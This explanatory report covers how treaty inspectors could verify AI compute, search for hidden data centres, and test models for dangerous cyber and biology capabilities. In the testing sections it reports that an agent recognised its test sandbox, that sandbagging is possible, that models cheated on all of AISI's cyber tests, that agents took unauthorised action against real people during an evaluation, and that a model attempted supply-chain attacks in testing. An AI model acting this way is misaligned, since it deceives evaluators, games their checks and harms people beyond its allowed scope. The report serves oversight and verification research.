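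An error of 10 percent would hardly matter in a national estimate, but it could make a check of one site's chip-hours useless. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can't explain 10 percent of them, 720,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for each month. In less than four months, that would be enough to hide a training run like DeepSeek's, which took 2.788 million chip-hours.

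Power meters can show roughly how hard chips are working, but the same power can support different amounts of useful calculation. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem because inspectors would have to know how efficiently a given task could run and how much power it should draw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that identifying tasks from power use alone is difficult if a state is trying to mislead inspectors. Temporary access to the code could make identification feasible, but it would reveal much more secret information.

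Inspectors can test the declaration more directly by re-running some of the work. The developer regularly saves the model's state during training. Inspectors choose a stretch between two saved states at random, repeat the training from the first and compare the result with the second. Repeating this kind of calculation does not always produce identical results, so inspectors need to control the conditions or allow for small differences.

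The developer must not be able to change the saved states after learning which stretch the inspectors have chosen. The example rules in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* include a cryptographic commitment for each saved state, in which the developer gives an independent body a short fingerprint of the saved file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

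Checking samples of training takes far more resources than checking chips. If a developer divided its training into 1,000 segments and falsified ten of them, inspectors would have to re-run 258, about a quarter of the training, for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If it had falsified 100, they would have to re-run only 29. Re-running is therefore better suited to finding large falsifications than small ones. Inspectors also need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, and no such site is ready.

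Network taps would intercept the data that chips send each other and check it against the declared work. A related proposal puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, where it could compare the chip's memory with the declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Features built into the chips could reveal more, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be based in the rival country.

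Inspectors could also limit what a site can do. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Nobody would have to show inspectors any code, and the necessary equipment is close to what already exists. Inspectors would need physical access to make sure the limits stayed in place.

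Some rules can't be verified from total compute alone. According to *A system overview*, checking only the number of operations used to train a model, or the split between training and inference, will probably not be enough. Two models trained with the same compute can have very different capabilities.

Baker and colleagues find six largely independent ways to verify compliance: on-chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Suppose each had a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation. If they failed independently, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one would detect it (1 − 0.6⁶). But whistleblowing, interviews and some intelligence work depend on the same staff being willing to talk. If those three methods always succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 87 percent (1 − 0.6⁴).

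### Searching for hidden sites

An undeclared data centre has no inspection cameras inside, so inspectors have to look for its effects on its surroundings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts search methods by the cooperation they need. A state can use some of them alone, while others require access to the other side's airspace or help from its electricity companies.

Large sites are easier to find because they use more power. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs around 150 megawatts. The same compute from B200s needs about 83 megawatts of IT power, using the ratios in "Measuring data centres from power, images and public records". Inspectors who search for sites above a fixed number of megawatts will miss more compute as chips improve. A B200 site with 10,000 H100e of compute needs about 8 megawatts, which is not unusual for an industrial building.

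Satellites are most useful during construction, while the cooling equipment and power connections are going in. Heat images can show whether a finished building is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite, takes them day and night with pixels 3.5 metres wide, small enough to distinguish neighbouring buildings. But many factories also give off heat, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Electricity companies could list large customers whose business doesn't explain their consumption, but the companies' records wouldn't include power that a site generates itself.

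People may be the weakest point of a secret project. Suppose 500 employees know about a hidden site, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report that year is 92 percent. With 50 employees, it is 22 percent. Both numbers are probably too high for a state project, because the state would choose loyal staff and could threaten them all. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

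Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without an agreement. The Institute for Progress recommends that US agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute. But evidence from spying is hard to use in a treaty dispute, because the agency may not want to reveal its source and third parties can't easily check its claims.

Sales records give a rough limit on how much compute could be hidden today. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The paper uses that figure as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

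This bound is too loose for a single hidden cluster, which is likely to be much smaller because many of the million chips probably belong to small companies that attract no attention. But it is too tight in another respect, because knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is now. Megaspeed, for example, was the known buyer of the 50,000 processors that Nvidia could not find. The bound is also in chips rather than computing power, and a million B200s would be 2.5 million H100e. The paper concludes that a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but that searchers can't completely rule out a hidden one.

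A state might instead combine ordinary computers in many places, but this looks much less practical than a hidden data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. It also cites an estimate that training a leading model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world, far too many to enlist in secret.

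### Data centres under the sea

Underwater data centres already exist on a small scale, so a state might consider hiding one on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) assesses whether a state could train a leading model there on 100,000 H100e and whether other countries would notice.

The best-known example is Microsoft's Project Natick, a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers that drew 240 kilowatts and operated off the Scottish islands of Orkney from 2018 to 2020. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 megawatts, more than 600 times as much, and perhaps 75 to 100 larger capsules. Existing undersea cables could deliver that much power, and seawater would cool the chips.

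Repairs are the main obstacle. Fewer than 1 percent of Natick's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but nobody could fix the ones that did. Large training runs are interrupted often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Not all of these would require a visit, but technicians often have to unplug a connector or clean a fibre by hand. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would be expensive and take a long time.

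The waste heat would rarely give the site away. Teague and colleagues estimate how much the water would warm up as it flowed past:

**warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of water that mixes)**

For a 150-megawatt site 300 metres wide in a calm lake 35 metres deep, with water moving at half a centimetre per second, the temperature rise comes to 0.68°C, which is above the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C in the calmer ocean basins. In most open coastal water, currents would dilute the heat until it was indistinguishable from that variation. Satellites that measure sea temperature accurately also have pixels that are large compared with the site.

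Sound travels better. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, and an underwater microphone could probably pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. However, ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum, so the microphone alone couldn't identify the source. An underwater drone with sonar could then map the seabed to show what was there. A country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so a treaty would need to explicitly permit inspectors to use both the microphone and the drone there.

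Construction would be much easier to notice. Building the capsules requires similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables that a data centre needs. Monitors can use satellites to watch the shipyards, track the ships and identify any that stop broadcasting their position. But this surveillance has to start before the cable is laid, because neither optical nor radar satellites can detect the finished site.

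Teague and colleagues think a treaty violator is much less likely to use underwater sites than underground or disguised sites on land, because land sites are easier to maintain. Their argument is convincing for large training runs, because it rests on repair needs that Meta has documented. It would be weaker if chips and connections became reliable enough to run unattended. For now, inspectors with limited money should probably search mainly on land and monitor the cable ships, which are few enough to track cheaply.

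### How much a determined state could hide

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives the most specific estimate of how much compute could escape a treaty. Under Plan A, its recommended course, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's data centres. The project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting one year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection.

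That median depends on the scenario's assumption that the world will have about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. The median is 0.75 percent of that total, and the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, which is well below the median but within the interval.

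The estimate assumes that American officials enforce the plan's policies competently, which is demanding given their record. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, or 3.3 percent of the world total. Even the bottom of its interval, 290,000 H100e, is a slightly larger share than Plan A's 1.4 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the smuggling took several years and left evidence that prosecutors later used. Still, the United States would have to enforce its rules much better than it has to keep diversion within Plan A's range.

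The model assumes that compute is a main driver of AI progress, so a covert project with few chips would advance slowly. Better algorithms would help it catch up, and ideas leak across borders more easily than chips do. Plan A therefore allows declared compute to grow but tightly restricts research on algorithms.

In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors said a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading developers had before the deal. The author gave a roughly 10 percent chance that such a project would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then. By these estimates, the deal's political survival is a bigger worry than hidden compute.

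One critic thinks the plan exaggerates the danger of covert projects. They put the chance that spies would discover one at over 70 percent, and argue that two governments frightened enough to sign such a treaty might not want to cheat. Spies wouldn't need to be especially good to come close to that figure, because a 10 percent chance of discovery each year gives a 69 percent chance over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040. The critic's estimate is also compatible with the plan's 10 percent chance that a covert project succeeds, since a project could stay hidden and still fail to build the intended AI.

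The same critic points out that most AI chips may break after about five years. If so, and if the project can't replace them, most chips diverted in 2028 would have failed by 2033, long before the scenario ends. This could greatly reduce the threat, but the five-year figure is the critic's impression, and chips might last longer if the project ran them gently.

The critic would prefer to dismantle the factories that make AI chips. One of the plan's authors replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, because everyone else would have so much more compute. If the world had stopped making AI chips, the same 100,000 might be enough to take the lead. How much hidden compute inspectors can tolerate therefore depends on how much declared compute the treaty allows.

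Other critics worry that Plan A underestimates the danger of hidden compute because it assumes that AI will keep needing so much compute. If researchers found a far more efficient way to train models, even a small hidden cluster could be dangerous. One of Plan A's authors replied that sudden breakthroughs that work with much less compute than the leaders use have been rare. That is reasonable evidence about the past, but inspectors can't detect such a breakthrough by counting chips.

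Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that under the verification system each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. According to Friedman, the project concedes in its own assessment that core work on inspections, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule, yet the scenario has it all in place in about three years. The plan aims to monitor about 99 percent of the world's AI compute. With 200 million H100e in the world, the remaining 1 percent would be 2 million, more than the 1.5 million that the project expects a cheating state to hide.

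## Testing models for dangerous capabilities with limited access

Assessors have to test models to find out what they can do, because counting the chips used to train them, declared or hidden, doesn't show this. Unless anyone can download a model, its developer decides how much access assessors get.

### Why a test result is a minimum

A model that breaks into a test network can do so under those conditions, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been held back by poor tools, too small a budget or safeguards that made it refuse. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and a capable model can look harmless when that effort is weak.

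The computing budget matters a lot when a model works alone for hours. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable models appear, how hard a task they can solve and how fast the leading models seem to improve. Its test on Zero Energy, the simulated company network that OpenAI's models broke into, shows how large the effect could be. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security, so a cap of 70 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. Engadget reported that the fastest run cost about $50, enough for roughly 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token. If no run used fewer tokens than that, none would have succeeded under a cap of 20 million.

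A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed-off test environment (a sandbox). Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating the test. A model that knows this much could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The experiment doesn't show that any model has sandbagged, but assessors can no longer assume that a model can't tell where it is.

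Assessors also have to read the record of a run before they count it as a success, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber capability. A model that finds the answer in a file the testers left behind, for example, hasn't shown that it could carry out the attack.

A reassuring test result can quickly become outdated as newer models appear. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

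### How much a series of failures rules out

The arithmetic for random checks of chips also applies to test runs. If a model has a fixed chance p of succeeding in each run, and the runs are independent, then:

**chance of failing all n runs = (1 − p)ⁿ**

After 20 failures, the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 20 failures only 5 percent of the time:

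1. (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05.
2. 1 − p = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861.
3. p = 13.9%.

A model that failed 20 times could still have a true success rate of about 14 percent. An attacker who tried ten times at that rate would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

An assessor learns less from real runs than this calculation suggests, because the runs usually share the same prompts, tools, budget and safeguards. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a missing tool makes success impossible. Even a model that would otherwise always succeed then has a one-in-ten chance of failing all 20 runs, and the same chance of failing all 2,000. Changing the prompts and tools would probably be more useful than adding runs. The calculation also applies only to the task tested,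 so 20 failures against one network are weak evidence about how the model would perform against another.

Small numbers of runs also make successes hard to interpret. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an easier simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it and in 6 of 10 later. The model or the set-up may have improved, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the true success rate were 45 percent in both rounds of testing.

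### What each level of access allows

| Access | What it adds | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Shows what an ordinary customer can get | The safeguards may be hiding the ability |
| Early access | Results before the public has the model | The released version may differ, and testing time may have been short |
| Safeguards removed | Tests of requests that the model would normally refuse | Tools, prompts or budget may have been too weak |
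| Downloadable weights | Unlimited runs and further training, without the developer's consent | Someone may later train or equip the model better |
| Internal records and staff | Evidence about internal use and earlier tests | The developer may have withheld something |

An assessor often has several kinds of access at once. For example, early access to a model with its safeguards removed is much more informative than early access alone.

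A researcher who uses only the public service may not get the same behaviour as other customers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can become more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and a tester who keeps asking for cyberattacks could well be flagged. Testing the public service is still the right way to find out what a criminal with an ordinary account could do.

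But a model's underlying ability matters too, because safeguards can fail. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* noted that testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, though the time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

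An assessor who can download a model's weights can also train the model further, and so can an attacker. AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective, but its effect didn't necessarily last after further training. An assessor who tested such a model only as downloaded could therefore underestimate the danger.

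More access also makes testing more dangerous. AISI disclosed in an incident report that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026. The institute has since tightened its security. It ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, which was safer but meant the models couldn't look anything up.

### The Zero Energy test

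AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the network has three separately administered parts for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual machines.

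Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. Its goal, with no instructions on how to reach it, was to recover the scrambled password (the "hash") of the chief administrator account in the research part of the network, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike The Last Ones, this network had no planted way in.

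Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical problem cut short another GPT-6 Astra run. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent at 95 percent confidence, and 11 out of 11 imply at least 76 percent.

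These rates apply only under the conditions of the test. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and there were no human or AI defenders to respond to an alarm. The error in the router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. For the next version, AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the network.

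Other conditions made the task easier. The institute had turned off a group of Windows security features because they worked badly in the simulation. One of these, Credential Guard, protects stored login details, so its absence may have opened some routes to the password. The machines also lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards.

However, a real company could be easier to attack in other ways, because it has staff who can be deceived and old systems that have been forgotten, while Zero Energy has neither. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

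The runs show that once GPT-6.2 Astra is inside a small, hardened Windows network without active defenders, it can usually take over the network's most sensitive part for less than $200. AISI did not measure how much the model would help a human attacker, or how often it could get in from outside.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model as a service a week earlier and planned to make its weights downloadable within days. AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they called the results preliminary (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

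One test was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model is given a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, passing several milestones on the way. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks the month before. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

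If these were 41 independent runs of one task, 41 failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 7 percent. But they were 41 different tasks, all in V8, so 7 percent is at best a rough limit for similar flaws in V8 and can't be applied to software in general.

The assessors also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with up to 100 million tokens. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

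| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |

The assessors concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if it started with access to them. One success in ten attempts shows that the model has the ability, but its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate is 10 percent, an attacker would need 22 independent attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Anyone running downloaded weights on their own chips could run that many, though on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

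The comparison of ability is reasonably fair because the American models ran with their safeguards disabled and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. But it understates how useful Kimi K3 would be, relative to the American models, to an ordinary user with bad intentions, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on.

CAISI also scores models on a single scale of cyber capability. A 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50 percent chance on a given task would have a 91 percent chance if it were 400 points stronger. Kimi K3's score is particularly uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores also include results from different kinds of cyber task.

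### Measuring help to people in biology

The usual worry about biological weapons is that a model could help someone who lacks the skills to make them. Measuring this directly requires comparing people who use the model with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic code. About half the novices could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

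In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five) of the internet group, so there was no sign that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but a gap this large could be due to chance.

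Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI having somewhat lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The participants had little laboratory experience and used models from mid-2025. Newer models, or better instruction in how to use them, might help more.

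Tests that score only a model's answers can give a very different impression. In its summary of AISI's work, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that models outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. It also says that models have helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach, but gives no numbers. The trial suggests that a high score on written questions doesn't translate directly into success in the laboratory.

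DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, has the same limitation. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). About 30 models generally answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's researchers wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model, but a score for correct answers doesn't show whether a novice could understand the answers, notice the wrong ones and carry out the procedure.

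### When the same model gets different verdicts

Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, in which a model has to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved none of the hardest challenges, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

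| FrontierCyber category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The two results are compatible because ExploitBench supplies the flaw and FrontierCyber doesn't. But headlines about the perfect score and the total failure at elite level would give readers opposite impressions of the same model. The category labels also poorly predict which challenges are difficult for the model, since it did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Now that one model has scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the benchmark can't measure how much stronger the next one is.

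Assessors disagreed about how far behind the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI estimated about eight months, based on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. AISI compared open-weight with closed models on cyber tasks only and estimated a gap of four to seven months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

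They also disagreed about the trend. CAISI found that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, while an index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from a range of 6–10 months in 2025, but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps by closed ones. The choice of tasks can account for much of this disagreement. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was strong in mathematics and weak in cybersecurity, and a model like that will look closer to the leaders the more mathematics a test includes.

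Even a single test can lead to different verdicts, depending on how "capable" is defined. Kimi K3 and the best American models have all completed The Last Ones at least once, but only the American models completed the attack in more than half of their attempts.

### Would one result cross three companies' thresholds?

Developers use categories of their own to decide when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI calls its highest level for cybersecurity "Critical", and a model can reach it in either of two ways:

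- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turns them into working attacks of every severity, without human help.
- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Zero Energy comes close to meeting the latter condition. The models received only a goal, devised new techniques and defeated a hardened network. However, the network was simulated, and the models skipped part of the attack because of the router error. The result strongly supports a Critical rating but would not quite be conclusive on its own.

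Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, and it prepared its safeguards accordingly without waiting for such a test. This is a sensible way to use a threshold when tests show only a model's minimum capabilities, because a company that waited for proof might act too late. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. Gooding reported that by then OpenAI had evidence that the model could find exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own.

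Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model would reach the cyber threshold if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Zero Energy alone couldn't establish that a model had reached this threshold, because the harm depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. An assessor would also have to estimate all three.

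The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to studying the risk of cyberattacks but set no formal threshold for them, so no cyberattack test result could have crossed one.

Under these definitions, Zero Energy would probably count as crossing OpenAI's threshold, would be one piece of evidence towards Google DeepMind's, and would not trigger any formal step at Anthropic. The companies revise their policies often, so this comparison holds only for these versions. As long as the definitions differ, readers can't use a company's announcement that its model has or hasn't reached a threshold to rank that model against a rival's.

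### What voluntary access leaves undisclosed

In October 2026, US agencies led by the cyber defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency recommended independent testing of the most advanced models. Their guidance mainly concerns how to keep models inside their test environments and is voluntary, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). A developer can therefore refuse outside testers, or give them less access than they ask for, without violating it.

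Some companies have nevertheless voluntarily given testers quite extensive access. CAISI and AISI had American models with their safeguards disabled when they assessed Kimi K3, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined four companies' internal models. But the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't include the terms on which the American companies provided their models, such as how long the testers had each one or whether the companies could object to anything before publication.

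The public also can't tell how many tests have gone unreported, because companies may be free to withdraw quietly, as they were in METR's exercise. If no outside assessment of a model has been published, the developer may have refused one, an assessor may have kept the results private, or nobody may have asked for one. Developers with something to hide are presumably less likely to cooperate, so the published results may make the industry look safer than it is.

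Some secrecy protects the tests themselves. Scale kept DualChem's data private because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests. But this also means outsiders can't check whether the questions are good.

For Chinese open-weight models, getting access is a smaller problem than knowing what to look for. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned that their behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". A test of how well a model attacks a network, for example, wouldn't reveal whether it writes unsafe code for certain users. Part of the committee's report is classified, so outsiders can't fully judge the evidence for its warning.

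## Counting unreleased models and judging what they can do

Developers have models that no outsider has tested. To estimate how many there are and what they can do, outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence than tests and decide what counts as one model.

### What counts as one model

The word "model" can refer to several different things, and each is the right unit for some question.

| Unit | Example | Question it helps to answer |
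|---|---|---|
| Family | GPT-6.2, which includes Astra and Sol | Who is developing models? |
| Version | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Which models need testing? |
| Fine-tuned copy | A company's own variant of a downloadable model | How far has a model spread? |
| Checkpoint | Weights saved partway through training | What could a thief take? |
| Running copy | One set of weights loaded onto chips | How much work can the models do at once? |

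In July 2025 the Chinese state institute CAICT counted 1,509 AI models in China out of 3,755 worldwide, or 40 percent, according to Mexico Business News' *China Tops AI with 1,509 Models, Aiming to Lead Global AI Rules*. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) describes these as "large" models that developers have released, so the count leaves out any that a company or ministry keeps private.

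Gu repeated the 1,509 figure that November without saying what counted as a model. The same article mentions more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. That is over 100 times the national count, so CAICT must have left out nearly all fine-tuned copies. It may have counted different sizes of the same model separately. If so, a developer who released a model in eight sizes would add eight to the total, while a much stronger model released in one size would add one. China's 40 percent share of the count is therefore poor evidence of its share of the world's AI capabilities.

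Counting only models above a training-compute threshold avoids much of this problem. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI considers training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. The higher figure is 8 percent of CAICT's world total for 2025.

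More models pass a fixed compute threshold each year as developers acquire more compute. Epoch AI therefore uses two categories. It calls a model "large-scale" if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations, whenever it was released, and "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute at its release. The frontier category is better for tracking the leading models, though a fixed threshold suits a legal rule.

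### Estimating undisclosed training compute

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model. If an assessor knows the model's size and the amount of training data, the usual estimate is:

**training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training data**

The parameters are the model's weights. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

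An assessor who knows about the chips instead can use:

**training operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed per second × share of the peak achieved**

DeepSeek disclosed enough about its V3 model to try both. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, whose peak speed at 16 bits is 989 trillion operations per second. Suppose the chips achieved 40 percent of that:

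1. From size and data: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. From chips: 2.788 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 40% = 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

Both results are well below the EU threshold. Even if DeepSeek used 50% more chip-hours than it reported, as ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate assumed, the second result would be 6 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold.

Which parameter count goes into the formula matters much more. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only a small part of them for each token. An assessor who used the full 671 billion would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place V3 far above the threshold.

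When a developer discloses none of these inputs, benchmark scores can help. Epoch AI searched leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models, for models that might have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It looked for scores at least as good as that of the weakest of three early models known to exceed the threshold. This search produces candidates for closer study, but a high score doesn't prove that a model exceeds the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same score with less compute. The search also misses any model that has never appeared on a leaderboard.

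### Evidence of stronger models inside the companies

The best public evidence about unreleased models comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three recent internal models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022.

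That makes at least four models at one company. The numbering doesn't help estimate how many others there are, because Anthropic uses different code names internally. The code names also don't show whether any of the three recent models later became a public product.

The internal models seem stronger than the public ones, but how much stronger depends on the measure. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", another of the company's models, and said it would be for internal use only. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. That is about a month of progress. He suspects this gap understates Model 2's usefulness because Anthropic did not train it for a broad range of skills.

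Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. But METR estimated that the company's overall progress had about doubled in speed. A twelvefold self-reported gain in productivity evidently doesn't mean that the model is 12 times as capable or that the company moves 12 times as fast.

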